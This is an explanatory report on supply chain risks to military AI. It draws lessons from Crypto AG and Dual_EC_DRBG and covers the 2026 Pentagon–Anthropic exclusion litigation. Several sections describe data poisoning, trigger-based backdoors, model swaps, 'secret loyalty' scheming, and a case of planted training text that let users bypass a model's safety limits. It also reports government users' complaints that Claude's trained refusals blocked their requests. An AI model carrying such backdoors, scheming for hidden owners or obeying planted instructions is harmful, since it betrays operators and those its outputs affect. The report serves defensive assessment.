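# Lessons from historical supply chain compromises for securing AI in defence systems

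## How AI reaches a defence system and where it can be compromised

In a supply chain compromise, an attacker alters a product before it reaches its user, through someone who makes, ships or updates it. The product may be a chip, a cipher machine, a program or, more recently, an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The user receives it through the normal channel with the normal paperwork and installs it.

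Attackers compromise suppliers to gain access and scale. A defence network is guarded, but its owners must let in new equipment, software updates, and the people who maintain both. An alteration made at the supplier enters with them, and it also reaches the supplier's other customers with little extra effort. In the 2025 compromise known as Shai-Hulud, attackers altered a handful of widely used packages, which are reusable pieces of code, in a public registry. Routine updates then spread the change. Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, puts the number of compromised projects at up to 25,000.

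AI reaches a defence system by the same routes as other software, but a model includes weights as well as code. Weights are the numbers that determine what the model does. Training sets them using data that many strangers may have written.

### What armed forces use and who supplies it

Most of the public detail is about American systems. The best documented is Maven Smart System, a platform on which US and some NATO staff view intelligence and choose targets. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that computer-vision models search drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target. A person can then check the label, compare the weapons within reach, and order the strike from the same screen. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the platform had passed 100,000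 users, up from about 50,000 in January. At the event Harper covered, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the platform with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

Several parties supply the components. The data-analytics company Palantir integrates the software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US government's imagery agency, has produced computer-vision models, and Anthropic provided the language models before the Pentagon moved to exclude it. In May 2026 the US War Department, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. By then, more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform.

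In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) add recruiting, logistics and cybersecurity to the list of uses, and argue that a military which mostly rents its AI has limited power to oversee the models and the data behind them. They are critics of that dependence, but the War Department's own announcement confirms that commercial firms supply the advanced AI on its classified networks.

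### An invented reconnaissance model

Suppose an army wants a model that detects armoured vehicles in drone and satellite images. Each step in this hypothetical example follows ordinary practice.

The model depends on chips both in the data centre where a company trains it and in the ground station where the army runs it. Different firms design, manufacture and assemble these chips, and the circuit boards that hold them carry firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware.

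A deep stack of software runs on the chips. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured 48 open-source projects of the kind that an AI system combines. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies on other packages. Including everything those packages need in turn brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, which is more than any army's staff will read.

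The company next collects several hundred million captioned photographs from the web and trains a model on them. This first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. It produces a base model, which is general enough to tell a truck from a tree. The company puts it on a public repository as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its weights. Hugging Face, the main repository for such models, hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI.

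The army's contractor starts from that base model. *AutoDetect* (2025), a laboratory study of attacks on vehicle-recognition models, describes the use of very large open datasets and pre-trained models as widely accepted in civilian computer vision. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) reports that defence and intelligence agencies frequently adapt public models too. One reason, according to *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), is that good labelled data for military use is scarce, so a force may have to train on open data or adjust a model that someone else trained.

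That adjustment is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. The contractor's staff label thousands of pictures of T-72 tanks, T-90 tanks and objects that are not tanks, such as tractors. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that such negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. If the pictures are classified, the contractor needs secure machines, because the Pentagon cannot train on classified data in commercial data centres, according to a senior research official who spoke at the conference that Harper covered. In the invented case, the last stage of training therefore happens on secure machines, but it starts with weights that came from an open website.

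The contractor puts the finished weights and the code that loads them into a file and delivers it. An integrator connects the model to the analysts' screens.

A deployed model soon needs updating because opponents modify their vehicles and change their camouflage. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed datasets go out of date quickly, and she criticises approval processes that freeze a model in time. Freezing does help protect integrity, because retraining produces new weights, and approval of the old weights does not establish the integrity of the new ones. An army that updates its model monthly therefore needs checks it can repeat each month. If the army rents the model over a network, it may not see an update happen, since the provider can replace the model on its own servers.

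Each stage gives different people the chance to alter something:

| Stage | Who could alter it | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Designers, manufacturers, assemblers, shippers, repair staff | Circuits, boards and firmware |
| Software | Package maintainers, anyone who takes over their accounts, operators of build systems | The code that reads data, trains the model or loads it |
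| Pre-training data | Anyone who can publish where the developer collects; the developer's data staff | What the model learns first |
| Base model | The developer's staff, the repository's operator, an intruder at either | The weights, the code packed with them, or the whole file |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor's engineers, labelling staff, suppliers of images | Pictures, labels and the final weights |
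| Delivery | The contractor's release staff, the carrier, the integrator | Which file arrives and how it is set up |
| Updates | All of these people again | Anything above, after the first approval |

An attacker who intervenes at an early stage needs less access but has less control over the result. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy study of attacks on advanced models, concentrates on data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An outsider can poison pre-training data by publishing material on the public web, but cannot tell whether it will get through the developer's filters or have the desired effect. Fine-tuning data usually comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who can study the filters first.

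Banerjee and Aarne also worry about a model swap, in which someone trains an altered model separately and substitutes it for the genuine weights. They worry less about crude edits to existing weights, because a developer who saved snapshots during training can detect the damage by comparing the weights with the snapshots. The army in the example has no snapshots unless its contract provided for them. They rate states as the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. They expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware.

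Many buyers could not fill in such a table for their own systems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents, so the figure is an indication at best.

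### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Integrity means freedom from unauthorised change, and it is distinct from secrecy and availability. If a spy copies the reconnaissance model, the army loses secrecy, but its own copy still works. If jamming cuts the drone's link, the army loses availability, and everyone at the screen knows it. If someone alters the weights, the army loses integrity, but the screen may look the same as before. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention compared with the other two. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, and a published framework already existed for defending against weight theft, but there was no equivalent for integrity when they wrote.

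They divide attacks on integrity by aim. Model sabotage makes a model perform worse, so the reconnaissance model misses more tanks everywhere. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends, so it finds tanks as well as ever except in the circumstances the attacker cares about. Ordinary performance tests will usually expose sabotage if the tester knows how well the model ought to do, but a subverted model can pass them.

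Banerjee and Aarne describe forms of subversion that range from crude to sophisticated. The crudest is systematic ideological bias, a constant political slant that evaluators can find by asking a model many political questions. It concerns language models more than vehicle detectors. A basic backdoor is more sophisticated. In any product, a backdoor is a hidden function that its author can use and the owner does not know about. In a model, it is hidden behaviour set off by a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. Their military example is a drone that works normally until it meets a particular visual marker, then fails to engage. The most sophisticated form is a secret loyalty, where a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time could not yet do this, but expected that to change in the near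 future.

The study covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so it applies only partly to a narrow image model. For the reconnaissance model, the practical concerns are sabotage and backdoors. An army that lets language models act as agents on a classified network also has to consider the models' loyalties.

### Reading code and reading weights

A reviewer who suspects a program can read its code and may find, for example, an instruction to ignore one type of vehicle. Cesarano and Monperrus classify code, such as training scripts, and configuration files as symbolic artifacts, whose behaviour people can infer from the contents or check by rebuilding them from source. They classify model weights as trained artifacts. Data, the training procedure and chance together shape the weights, and inspecting the numbers does not reveal what the model will do. Researchers have methods for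 finding malicious patterns inside weights, but Banerjee and Aarne call these methods, and every other defence they review, significantly underdeveloped.

Comparing files is less useful for checking an AI model than for checking ordinary software. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The army can use a matching hash to confirm that it received the file the contractor sent, but not to learn how the contractor made it. A second party can sometimes rebuild ordinary software and get an identical file, but training does not repeat exactly, so nobody can retrain the reconnaissance model and expect the same weights.

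### What has happened in public view

Many compromises of hardware, ciphers and software are on the public record, some of them decades old. Attackers have also compromised AI software. Plexal and GCSCC list a malicious package that attackers passed off in 2022 as a component of PyTorch, a common training library. Cesarano and Monperrus cite roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, disclosed in February 2024, that ran hostile code on any machine that loaded them, and a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models, that stole cloud credentials in early 2026. All of these attacks worked through code, and none depended on changing what a model had learned.

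Researchers have changed what models learn in many laboratory experiments, but few cases are known outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The planted text let users bypass the model's safety limits. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, the Russian-linked Pravda network, and corrupted data on doses of the drug warfarin. The warfarin case was a research study, and none of the four involves a military system.

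Australia's cyber security centre states in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it identifies no victim. The US National Security Agency, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies co-sealed this guidance. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, is more cautious. The programme's researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories. They found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI and had not seen hidden triggers in the wild, but warned that this does not guarantee safety.

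As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an attacker subverting a fielded military AI system through its weights or training data. Hershkovitz's chapter on defence describes what poisoning could do to reconnaissance, targeting and logistics, but gives no instance of it. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a force that found such a compromise would have good reason to classify it, and a working backdoor is hard for its victim to detect.

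### The order of checks

Whoever decides whether to accept the reconnaissance model can first examine the suppliers and parts, then the evidence that links them, and only then test the model. A test that does not include a backdoor's trigger will not reveal the backdoor, so a good test result needs support from the earlier evidence.

1. The supplier: who owns the companies in the chain, and who can give them orders.
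2. Standards: whether anyone can explain the fixed values and rules on which the product's security rests.
3. Hardware: whether the equipment that arrived matches the design.
4. Software: the source code, the build that turns it into a running program, and the updates.
5. Training data: where it came from and who could add to it.
6. Weights: what may have changed in the base model, including during fine-tuning.
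7. Provenance: the record of where a model, dataset or component came from and what happened to it afterwards. It includes the bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, which for AI also covers models and datasets.
8. Attestation: evidence, from a supplier's signed statement or from hardware, about how a product came to be or what is running. Much of it relies on the digital signature, a value showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file.
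9. Testing: performance trials, inspection of the weights, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or reveal hidden behaviour.
10. Recovery: how to limit the damage, and what the army will use instead, if a compromise gets past the other nine.

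## Who controls the supplier

The first check is who owns the supplier and who can give it orders. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, would have passed most versions of that check, because the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought it in secret in 1970. It sold weakened machines to governments around the world, many of which thought a Swiss company was safe.

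### Crypto AG

Most of the public evidence comes from *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020), by Greg Miller of the Washington Post, working with the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF. The reporters obtained an internal CIA history of the operation and recollections by German intelligence officials. Both came from services that were proud of the operation, so they are better evidence of who owned the company than of how useful the machines were.

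American control of the company began before American ownership. In 1951 its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman not to sell his best machines to countries that Washington had not approved. The CIA later paid him to keep to the agreement. By 1967 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the inner workings of a new electronic model, although Hagelin still owned the firm. A buyer who investigated the firm's ownership that year would have correctly identified it as a private Swiss company with a famous founder.

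In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the sale behind bearer shares, which do not carry an owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. From then on the two services influenced hiring, product design and sales, while most of the staff believed they worked for an ordinary manufacturer.

The weakness was in the cipher, so there was no hidden transmitter or extra part for a customer to discover. The machines' output looked random, but its pattern repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find it. Only a few trusted governments received secure versions. Miller counts more than 120 countries among the customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican. According to the CIA's history, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from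 Crypto machines.

### The warning signs

Some of the company's engineers noticed the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger suspected that the firm was working with German intelligence, and on trips to Damascus he apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who joined the following year, tested the company's ciphers with a colleague and found them weaker than they should have been. She then designed a strong one, which went into 50 machines before managers noticed and stopped it.

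After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine officials concluded that their Crypto equipment had exposed their communications to Britain. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician secretly working with the intelligence services, to Buenos Aires. He told the officials that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that their main cipher machine was still secure, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

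In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman, in Tehran and held him for nine months. Buehler did not know who owned the company. The BND secretly paid the $1 million that secured his release, and Crypto dismissed him soon after he returned home. He and other former employees told their stories to journalists, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a detailed account of the NSA's links to the firm. Several countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

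The BND had sold its share to the CIA by then. The CIA owned the company until 2018, when new buyers acquired its assets. The press revealed the ownership in February 2020. That November, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services controlled the company.

### Why suspicious buyers kept buying

The best-documented reason comes from the Argentine episode. Officials were suspicious but had no proof, and the only experts who could explain the machine to them worked for its maker. Few foreign ministries employed people who could analyse a cipher from its circuits. Even Crypto's engineers, who had the designs, could show that a cipher was weak but not that the weakness was deliberate.

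The difficulty of switching probably mattered as well, although this is an inference. A cipher machine is useful only if the other end has a matching one, so a government that gave up Crypto had to replace the equipment in all its embassies at the same time. It also needed another supplier. A rival in another Western country might have had the same owners or ties to the same intelligence services, and a government that lacked the expertise to evaluate Crypto's machines could not have checked the rival's either.

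The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto machines because they distrusted the company's ties to the West, and this was enough to protect them. Distrust works for a buyer who can build a substitute, but most of Crypto's customers could not. They relied on Swiss neutrality and the company's good reputation instead of evidence, though neither showed who controlled the design. These qualities also made the company more valuable to its hidden owners.

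### What to ask an AI supplier

The contractor that delivers the reconnaissance model may be a domestic company with honest staff, as most of Crypto AG's staff were. The buyer can learn more about who controls it by asking four questions than by checking its nationality and reputation.

**Who owns the supplier?** The answer should include the people behind holding companies and nominees, investors with board seats or vetoes, and whoever supplies the critical design. The NSA had influence over Crypto's machines long before the CIA had shares in the company. For the reconnaissance model, this means identifying who owns the developer of the open-weight base model as well as the contractor. The answer can be grounds for rejecting a supplier but not for clearing it, because a front company will also give a satisfactory answer, and most of its employees will believe it.

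A government may be able to order a company to hand over data, alter a product or stop supplying it, regardless of who owns the company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In the United States, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without restrictions. An allied army that rents an American model should therefore also consider the US government's power over the supplier.

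The supplier can change the model after delivery if the model runs on the supplier's servers. If the army holds its own copy on a network the supplier cannot reach, the supplier has to send a new version and persuade someone to install it. The buyer needs a list of everyone with remote access, including cloud operators and maintenance staff.

A buyer should be able to verify a product without the supplier's help. Argentina had to ask the manufacturer whether the product was sound. An army should have its own testers or independent ones, with enough access to the model to test it properly. Technical proof of what is running also helps, but someone other than the supplier has to be able to check it.

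### Two American exclusion laws

The Pentagon can exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The laws define the term similarly, but the differences decided much of the litigation in 2026.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces it to concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law applies where an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system, in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its function. The department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

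The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.

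| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Broadest verb | Subvert | Manipulate |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
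| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require the usual advance procedure | Notice and a chance to respond first, or afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Court, in Anthropic's case | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result by the end of September 2026 | Exclusion set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Neither definition depends on the supplier's nationality. An American supplier can meet either one if the evidence supports it, and being foreign is not enough to meet either.

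### Bans on Chinese models

The US government has also excluded some models by name. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot or models for any purpose. In December 2025 the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to exclude from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The ban covers contractors' work for the department and allows limited waivers for purposes such as research. The act also provides for excluding AI made by other developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

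The best argument for these bans is that Chinese law can compel a company to obey Chinese intelligence. The company has little means of refusing an order, and the buyer would probably never learn of it. This argument holds even if no existing model shows signs of tampering. It is strongest for hosted services, where the operator sees every prompt and can replace the model at will. It is weaker for weights that the army has downloaded and runs on its own machines, because a later order cannot change an existing copy, although the order might have come before release.

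In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, in tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This is evidence of poor security, which should concern a buyer whatever the cause, but it does not show that anyone made the models insecure on purpose.

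In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published tests in which it asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and added political details irrelevant to the code. Severe vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of answers without such details and in 27% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An attacker might want a model to behave this way, but CrowdStrike did not allege that DeepSeek had designed the behaviour. It thought the behaviour could be an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's political line.

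No published test of a Chinese model has shown a backdoor planted on a government's orders. Excluding models by country of origin is therefore a precaution based on who could compel the developer. It is reasonable for a military buyer with good alternatives, but it gives no assurance about the models that are still allowed. A check of country of origin alone would not have ruled out Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence.

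### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon used both exclusion laws against Anthropic, an American company whose Claude models it had been using since 2024. The two sides agree on much of the history. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms of use for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine carries out attacks without human control. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those terms were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

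In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth held that a vendor should have no veto over military operations. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

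#### What each side said about control

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a prohibition. A commander could fairly object to that arrangement, whatever the company's motives.

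Anthropic answered in a sworn statement that its access to a Claude model ends once it hands the model over to the department or a prime contractor. After that, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. According to the statement, a deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the department and cloud providers test before they approve it. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude in the disputed operation.

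The government offered no evidence against this description, and its argument changed over time. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version and that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

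#### The August ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. She read that law as aimed at covert acts and hacking. Under that reading, a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She observed that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

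The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one himself. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Judge Lin concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

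#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The appeals court had already declined in April to suspend the separate exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713. It considered judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war more serious than financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, in No. 26-1049, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

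Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic, by its own account, trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the foreign operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. This reasoning did not depend on Claude having a secret off switch. Judge Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

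*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news report, quotes the opinion at length. On remote access, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the military cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that the law requires no bad motive. In its reading, to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it.

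Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that she read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as covering deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

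The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings are compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts' findings on free speech conflict. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, won a $200 million contract while doing so, and was excluded only when it refused a contract term. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

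#### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required. The panel had treated any such error as harmless because the department later heard the company's objections and rejected them.

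Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe the threats it had in mind. The petition for rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

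### Subversion, contract limits and dependence

The courts had to decide whether the label fitted the company. The label is too broad for someone deciding whether to accept a model. The dispute conflated covert subversion, openly stated contractual limits and dependence on one vendor, which each need different evidence and a different remedy.

In **covert subversion**, the supplier misrepresents the product and works against the customer, as Crypto AG did. Evidence of it would include concealed owners, undisclosed remote access, or a delivered file that differs from the approved one. The public record of the litigation contains no such evidence about Anthropic.

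A poisoned update remains a serious risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large model, so it supports checking each new version from every supplier. The Pentagon also argued that a company in a bitter quarrel with its customer has more reason to do harm. It might, and a buyer could reasonably check that company's next version more closely. But a supplier planning to subvert its customer would have good reason to avoid a quarrel, just as Crypto AG sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires to end one.

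**Open contractual limits** are visible before anyone signs. They can still cause trouble in wartime, because a prohibition that seemed clear at signing may be ambiguous during an operation, and the supplier may have trained some of its limits into the weights. The army can negotiate the wording, agree in advance who interprets it, test what the model refuses to do, or buy from someone else. For the reconnaissance model, the contractor should list every use that the licence forbids and every kind of request that the model has been trained to refuse. The army's testers can then look for refusals that are missing from the list and treat only those as a reason to suspect subversion.

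**Dependence on one vendor** is a risk even when the vendor is loyal and sets no conditions. The company may go bankrupt or raise its price, or its own government may order it to stop supplying. The Pentagon showed how dependent it had become on Anthropic when Hegseth described the company as a danger to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep providing its services for up to six months. The effort to remove Claude from military systems began under a 180-day deadline.

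Holding the weights solves part of this problem. An army with its own copy of the reconnaissance model and a contractual right to keep using it can carry on after a dispute. But the copy will go out of date, and updating it requires the training data and the skill to retrain the model. If only the contractor has both, the army depends on the contractor whatever the licence permits.

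## Standards and parameters that users cannot explain

A buyer who is satisfied with a supplier still has to check the fixed values and rules that the supplier took from elsewhere. Crypto AG could weaken only its own machines, but a weakness in a public standard affects every product that implements it, including products from companies unaware of the weakness. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved it in 2006 and withdrew it after newspapers reported in 2013 that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

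### What the generator does

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers make those keys from random numbers. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from physical sources, so it uses a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that such a generator is deterministic, so anyone who learns its internal state can calculate everything it will produce next. Two machines setting up an encrypted connection send some of these numbers openly and turn others into secret keys, so the state has to stay secret even when some of the output is public.

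Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two published constants, P and Q. Both are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which some calculations are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. P equals Q multiplied by some whole number. Nobody can feasibly work out that number from the two points, but a person who picks the number first and uses it to derive one point from the other already knows it. That person can use a short stretch of public output to recover the generator's internal state and predict later output, including the secret keys.

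A user looking at P and Q cannot tell whether anyone kept the number. NIST's document gave no origin for Q, and Shumow and Ferguson objected to this in 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*.

### How the standard won approval

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, confirms in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) that the NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG. According to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), the agency first took the algorithm to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), rather than to NIST, where academic cryptographers usually examine proposals. ANSI membership costs too much for most universities, and ISO admits only national bodies. The ISO committee already had a draft without Dual_EC_DRBG, which 19 of the 24 countries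 voting had approved. The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included the algorithm.

Some of the people drafting the standard asked about the constants. In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key pair, which meant a private half had existed. He wrote that a neutral method could have produced Q instead, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not seen why this mattered.

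Ferguson reported the possible backdoor to the ANSI group in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way", that existing devices using them needed certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but recommended against it. Its certification rules allowed only the original constants, so a careful manufacturer that replaced them would have lost its certificate.

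In early 2006, outside researchers reported a second flaw, a slight bias in the algorithm's output. NIST approved the algorithm unchanged in June. Discarding more of each output would have removed the bias and also closed the possible backdoor.

### The warning and the continued use

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both of Microsoft, made the problem public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier explained it to a general audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised readers never to use the algorithm. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm.

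Manufacturers kept including the algorithm even though, according to Bernstein and colleagues, most academic cryptographers then considered it dead. NIST later counted more than 50 certified cryptographic modules that contained it. It was the default generator in BSAFE, a code library that the company RSA Security sold to other software makers. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. A purchaser who relied on NIST's certificate had no reason to learn of a conference talk that contradicted it. The certificate was also not good evidence that the code worked, because in one certified version of OpenSSL, another widely used library, the self-test failed every time a user selected Dual_EC_DRBG.

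On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Five days later NIST reopened the standard for comment and advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. The following April NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft revised guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It told agencies to ask vendors whether their products used the algorithm. NIST issued the final revision a year later.

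### What is known about the NSA's role

Statements by NIST staff and the agency's records establish that the NSA designed the algorithm, supplied the constants, and argued for keeping them. The leaked documents describe a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The evidence for the payment to RSA comes from Reuters' reporting.

Nobody has published the secret number, so the belief that the NSA kept it is an inference, though a strong one. Edward Felten of Princeton, one of seven outside experts who reviewed NIST's process (NIST, 2014), judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Kostyuk and Landau treat this as fact.

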